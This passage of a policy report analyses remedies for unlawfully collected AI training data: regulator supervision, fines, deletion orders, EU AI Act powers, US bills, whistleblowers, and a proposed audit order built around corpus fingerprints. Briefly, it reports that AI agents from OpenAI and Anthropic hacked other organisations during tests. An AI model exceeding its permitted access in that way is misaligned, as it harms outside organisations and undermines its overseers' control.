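The Data Protection Commission calls early engagement "the most effective path" to innovation that respects privacy, and says it has secured significant improvements in companies' legal bases, transparency, protection of children and efforts to use only the data they need. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, told reporters that the ten developers had made "real commitments" that would help people understand and control how companies use their data. The ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) says an estimated 18 million AI users in Britain benefit from its work with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, which included stopping some processing until the companies could meet their legal obligations.

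The strongest arguments for supervision are its speed and reach. A few officials questioned most of the world's leading developers within two years, whereas Italy's fine against OpenAI was annulled because the case had passed to Ireland. Supervision also avoids much of the risk of annulment, since a company that agrees to change has nothing to appeal.

The regulators also present their work as a service to the industry. An ICO official said that "light-touch" interventions helped platforms bring their products to market, according to MLex's *AI products getting to market in UK*. That may encourage companies to come forward early, but a regulator that has advised on a product's design could find it awkward to condemn the product later.

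Both regulators say they keep formal powers in reserve, and their dealings with X and xAI support this. X stopped using the disputed posts only after the DPC went to court, and the ICO has moved xAI from supervision to investigation. Companies that cooperate can see the consequences of refusing, but so far these have been a court case lasting a few weeks and inquiries with no reported penalty.

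## Which remedies could constrain how a frontier dataset is assembled?

The remedies can be compared by applying them to one breach, the case of the 500 million stolen chat messages. The developer bought the messages from a supplier, and they made up 0.1% of its training corpus. It has since trained two successor models partly on the original model's output. Suppose it also has annual sales of €10 billion, a fifth of them in the EU.

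### Six remedies for one breach

The GDPR would allow a fine of up to €400 million, more than the estimated $375 million cost of retraining all three models. But a regulator could impose it only after learning that the messages were in the corpus, and the developer has little reason to disclose that. If the regulator has a 50% chance of finding out and the fine has a 50% chance of surviving in court, the expected fine is €100 million.

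Deleting the files would not change the three models, and deleting the models would also discard what they learned from lawful data. Excluding the messages and the original model's text from the next training run would take little effort, but the regulator can order this only for data it already knows about.

A consent decree that requires corpus audits can go further, because an auditor who samples every new corpus may find unlawful data from a supplier the regulator has never heard of. The FTC would still need evidence of one breach to get a decree.

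A ban on sales until the developer produces its records is the remedy for which the regulator needs to know the least, because it has to show only that records are missing. The developer earns about €5.5 million a day in the EU, so a 55-day ban would cost it about €300 million in sales. Italy's block on ChatGPT and Brazil's suspension of Meta's training both led to changes within two months. In the worked case, though, the developer has a contract with the supplier, perhaps with a written assurance that the senders consented. It could hand over the contract on the first day and resume selling a model trained on stolen messages.

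| Remedy | What the regulator must already know | Who checks compliance | Cost to the developer | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | That the corpus held the messages, without a legal basis | The regulator, which collects the money | Up to €400 million | A court annuls it, or the data was worth more |
| Deleting the files | Where every copy is | Usually the developer, by sworn statement | Almost nothing | The models keep what they learned, and the evidence disappears |
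| Deleting the models | Which models the messages influenced | Usually the developer, by sworn statement | About $375 million to retrain, plus lost customers | A court may find it disproportionate |
| Excluding the data from the next model | Where the messages are, and which text the original model wrote | An auditor, if the order provides for one | Almost nothing | Unlabelled copies slip through |
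| Consent decree with corpus audits | One earlier breach | An outside firm | Record-keeping and auditors' fees | The auditor trusts the company too much |
| Sales ban until records appear | That records are missing | The regulator, which reads them | About €5.5 million a day in lost EU sales | False records end it, and lost records make it permanent |

The decree and the ban make up for each other's weaknesses. A decree can define what counts as a valid record, including proof from the seller, and the threat of a ban gives the developer a strong reason to produce that record.

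### What the EU AI Act can reach

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has held some of the powers for such a combination. In the Commission's published text of the AI Act, Article 91 lets it demand the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Annex XI, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, requires this documentation to cover the provenance of the training data and how the developer obtained it. The Commission can therefore ask for the names of suppliers that a public summary may leave out. But the required detail depends on a model's size and risk, and the annex does not require a record for each document, so a paragraph about each supplier might be enough.

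If the documents are insufficient, *Article 92* lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission may demand the same access the developer's employees have, including source code and model weights, and may require the developer to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

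The regulation lists access to the model, its code and the machines that run it, but not to the training corpus, though the Commission could argue that Article 91 lets it demand parts of the corpus as information. With access to the weights, the Commission could calculate the probabilities that developers of closed models withhold from outsiders, and so test whether a marker planted on a web page had entered the corpus. But a test on the weights cannot show how the developer obtained a text.

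Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to meet its duties on documentation, copyright policy and public summaries, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers come close to a sales ban until the developer produces its records. The implementing regulation also allows an emergency ban based on preliminary evidence of a breach, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, a test that a missing contract would rarely meet.

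Article 93 also lets the Commission make a company's promises binding, something like a consent decree. This power covers only promises that address a systemic risk, which the act ties to the capabilities of the most powerful models, so a promise about where data came from probably would not qualify.

Under Article 101, the developer in the worked case could be fined up to 3% of turnover (€300 million) for withholding documents or giving misleading answers, even if its data was lawful. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1% for those failures, but Article 101 as published sets a single ceiling for all of them. The EU's Court of Justice can reduce or increase a fine as well as cancel it, so a badly justified amount need not wipe out the whole penalty, the way it did for Luxembourg's €746 million fine on Amazon.

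These powers mostly apply to missing paperwork. The act does not make lawful collection a general condition for selling a model. It does ban one method of collection, the untargeted scraping of faces for recognition databases, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists among nine prohibited practices. Clearview collects faces this way, but the act has no comparable ban for text. Developers must have a policy for complying with copyright law, but under *Recital 108* the AI Office checks only that they have one. National authorities still handle privacy breaches, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes.

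The outcome for the developer in the worked case therefore depends on its records. If it has no record of the supplier, it has breached its documentation duty, and the Commission can fine it or restrict the model. If it tells the Commission that the senders consented when it knows they did not, or never checked, it risks a fine for misleading information. If it has complete and honest records showing that it bought messages without the senders' consent, it has met that duty. The Commission would then have little to punish, and Ireland's DPC would have to bring a privacy case.

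The Commission must normally impose a fine within five years of the conduct, or of the end of a continuing breach. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time spent in court, whereas the OkCupid case took eleven and a half years.

Staffing may be a tighter limit. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office's first formal cases will probably not concern data. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked other organisations during tests. Proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027.

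### American bills on training records

Members of the U.S. Congress have proposed giving some of this power to the people whose work or data a developer used. The *TRAIN Act*, a bipartisan 2025 Senate bill, would let a copyright owner subpoena a developer's training records without first filing a lawsuit. If the owner swore to a good-faith belief that the developer had used their work, and the papers were in order, the clerk of any federal district court would have to issue the subpoena. The developer would then have to hand over copies of the owner's works, or records that identify them "with certainty". If it refused, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise.

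This would spare authors the long fight for discovery that preceded the Bartz settlement, but it has gaps. The owner would learn that a developer had used a book but not necessarily where the developer got it, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion because of where it got its books. Even if a court presumes copying, it may still find that the copying was fair use, as Judge Alsup did for training. The bill has no rule for a developer that has already destroyed its records, as OpenAI did with Books1 and Books2. It covers only copyright owners, so it would help few of the people who sent the 500 million messages.

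The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in July 2025, would let people sue anyone who used their personal data without express prior consent. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act*, they could recover punitive damages plus the greatest of their actual losses, three times the profits from the misuse, or $1,000. The bill would also void clauses that force users into private arbitration, and would leave stronger state laws in place, according to AGORA's *S2367 AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act 2025*. In a statement from Senator Hawley's office, Blumenthal argued that people need rights that do not rely "on government enforcement alone".

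At $1,000 a person, the cost of the worked case would depend on how many people sent the messages. If each sent 50, 10 million senders could claim $10 billion, as much as the developer's annual sales. If each sent almost 16,000, the number Scatter Lab held per user, the same 500 million messages would come from about 32,000 people, who could claim $32 million. The senders would also have to find out that the developer had their messages, and the bill gives them no equivalent of the TRAIN Act's subpoena.

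Neither bill is law. The House version of the TRAIN Act went to the Judiciary Committee after its introduction on 22 January 2026, according to PolicySoup's *TRAIN Act*. Another proposal, the CLEAR Act, which covers reporting the use of copyrighted works, was introduced in the Senate in February (Council for Innovation Promotion, 2026). All of them lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

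The White House opposes part of this agenda. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that the White House, in its March 2026 framework, calls training on copyrighted material lawful and urges Congress to leave the question to the courts. In September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's defence. A bill that only gives access to records may have better prospects than one that creates liability, because it would not decide whether training is fair use.

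### Insiders

A subpoena or document request works only if somebody knows what to ask for. In the worked case, the people most likely to know are the supplier's employees, followed by the developer's own data team. In August 2026 the Chinese business newspaper Yicai (2026) described three ways to report problems to the EU's AI Office. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach of the rules the office enforces. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain about its developer's documentation or copyright policy. People who work with AI providers can report breaches confidentially through a separate whistleblower tool. Yicai also quotes Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complaining that the EU learned of OpenAI's July hacking incident from a company blog post.

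Confidentiality doesn't protect a whistleblower whose employer can guess who made the report, so the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the act. The directive forbids retaliation against employees, contractors and suppliers' staff who had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. If an employer dismisses someone after a report, the employer must prove that it had another reason.

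This protection has two weak points for training data. Reports about stolen messages mostly concern privacy law, so the AI Office may be the wrong recipient, and a worker has to know which regulator to approach. Most frontier developers also train their models in the United States, where a dismissed engineer would normally have to rely on American law. The draft Great American AI Act, which two House members released in June 2026, would protect whistleblowers and require outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. In July the same members introduced part of it as a bill that would require audits of large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

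Protection also matters less if nobody acts on a report. Paris prosecutors opened their Siri investigation five years after Thomas Le Bonniec went public.

### Terms of an order that could bind a frontier developer

An order built from these pieces could have five main terms:

1. From the day it collects, buys or generates any data, the developer records the source, date, method and permission. It keeps these records for twelve years, whether or not it trains on the data and whether or not it releases the model.
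2. Before each training run, the developer files with the regulator a fingerprint of the whole corpus and its records.
3. The regulator chooses the auditor and the developer pays. The auditor picks samples after the developer has filed the fingerprint, can question suppliers, and can speak to staff in private.
4. The developer pays a set price for every token without a valid record. The price doubles if the gap remains at the next audit, and halves if the developer reports the gap itself within 30 days.
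5. If data proves unlawful, the developer hands the only copy to an independent custodian, withdraws the model trained on it within 90 days, and leaves the data and that model's writing out of its next run. Successors may stay in service behind filters for up to 18 months. The custodian destroys the copy once the tests are finished.

The first term responds to Anthropic's missing account of which books trained which models. Twelve years is slightly longer than the OkCupid case took. The term includes data the developer never trained on, because Anthropic's liability came from keeping pirated books, including after it had decided not to train on them. It also includes unreleased models, because a company can use one to write training text for the models it sells. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns developers that the AI Act may cover such models too.

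Filing a fingerprint of a training corpus commits the developer to a record of its contents before any investigation begins. Regulators had no such record to compare with OkCupid's answer to the FTC or Google's first statement on Street View. A developer could still file a false record, but it could not change that record later. It could also delete a document and keep the document's 32-byte fingerprint, which would preserve evidence of what the corpus contained and allow the rest to be checked against the filing.

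The term on auditors responds to the Facebook case, in which Facebook chose PwC as its auditor and PwC gave it three favourable reports. The AI Act already has a better model. Before the Commission appoints an outside expert, it checks for shared ownership and staff, and for contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous twelve months. The developer may object in writing but cannot veto the choice. Private interviews would give staff a safer way to speak than the Street View engineer's colleagues had.

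A price per token would settle in advance the question of how to count violations, on which the maximum penalty under an FTC order depends. The Bartz settlement suggests a rate. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 a book, which is 3 cents a token for a book of 100,000 tokens. At that rate the 15 billion tokens of stolen messages would cost

15,000,000,000 × $0.03 = $450 million

while a gap of one million tokens would cost $30,000. A program can find every document that has no record at all, so the regulator would need no estimate for those. Where a record exists, the whole dataset would count as undocumented if the seller could not prove consent for the people in the auditor's sample. The lower price for self-reporting takes up Gray's proposal for FTC orders.

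Staged deletion avoids two earlier mistakes. Google erased the Irish Street View data so quickly that nothing was left to examine, and the PIPC ordered Alipay's model destroyed eight months after Kakao Pay had stopped sending data. With staged deletion, the custodian keeps the evidence while the developer loses the use of it, and the deadlines apply to the newest models as well as the old one. The 90 days match the time Everalbum was given to delete its models.

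No regulator could impose all five terms today without the developer's agreement. The FTC could probably include them in a settlement. The DPC can audit a company and order it to change how it processes data, but it sets fines under the GDPR rather than from a fixed schedule. The Commission can appoint experts and restrict sales, but only to enforce the AI Act. Lawmakers would have to combine these powers to bind a developer that refuses to settle.

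### Objections and answers

Fingerprinting the corpus would take little computing or storage. At about four bytes a token, a 15-trillion-token corpus occupies 60 terabytes. One processor core hashing a gigabyte a second would finish in about 17 hours, and the fingerprints of 15 billion documents would fill about 480 gigabytes. At $200 an hour, the 250-hour review of 3,000 samples would cost $50,000. These figures are estimates, since no published audit of a frontier corpus gives an actual price.

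The larger burden on a developer would be giving up data when a seller can't prove consent, which is the purpose of the order. Old corpora are harder to document, because the developer may never have kept the records, and reconstructing them is slow. The order could let a developer declare such gaps once, in an inventory with a closing date, and apply the full requirement only to later data. This would forgive some past breaches, and a developer could try to pass off new data as old. The filed fingerprint would limit that, because anything missing from the inventory would count as new.

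Developers also say that their choice of data is a trade secret, which is xAI's main complaint about California's law. The order would not require anything to be published. A fingerprint does not reveal what a corpus contains, and the auditor would read samples on the developer's own machines. The Commission's rules already require its experts to keep secrets, and it must check their security before appointing them. Even so, in its *Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements on GPAI Model Evaluations* (2026), the trade association CCIA Europe asked for stronger rights of defence and better protection of models when the Commission evaluates them. An audit of the corpus would carry less risk than those evaluations, because the auditor could do most of the work without the weights. But a list of every supplier would be valuable to a rival, and the developer could not make it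 secret again after a leak.

A strict order could also favour developers in countries without one. The AI Act partly deals with this by covering any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, as Stan reports. Under *Recital 106*, the copyright duty applies even if the training took place outside the EU. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published an EU summary and promised changes to the ICO, so some foreign companies will do paperwork to keep a market. It is unknown whether they would open a corpus to an auditor. In the worked case, leaving the EU would cost €2 billion a year in sales, far more than the audits. Enforcement had little effect on Clearview, which had no European sales to lose, and the order would have little effect on a developer in the same position or on a foreign open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

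An FTC order has a different problem, which is that it puts the one company it binds at a disadvantage to American competitors that carry on as before. A law that applied the first three terms to every large developer would remove that disadvantage and reserve the penalties and deletion for developers that break it.

The order is weakest on text that other models wrote. A developer can record which model produced each synthetic document, so it can drop the output of a model that later proves tainted. If the text came from another company's model, the developer would also need the fingerprint and records of that company, which may not be under any order. A contract could require that company to provide them, at least where the developer pays for the output.

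Web pages written by models are even harder to trace, because nothing reliably identifies which model wrote them. An auditor could not trace such a page back to the stolen messages even with complete records from the developer. But if the custodian still held the messages, it could search new corpora for any that the original model had repeated word for word. That is a reason not to destroy the messages until the last successor model has gone out of service.
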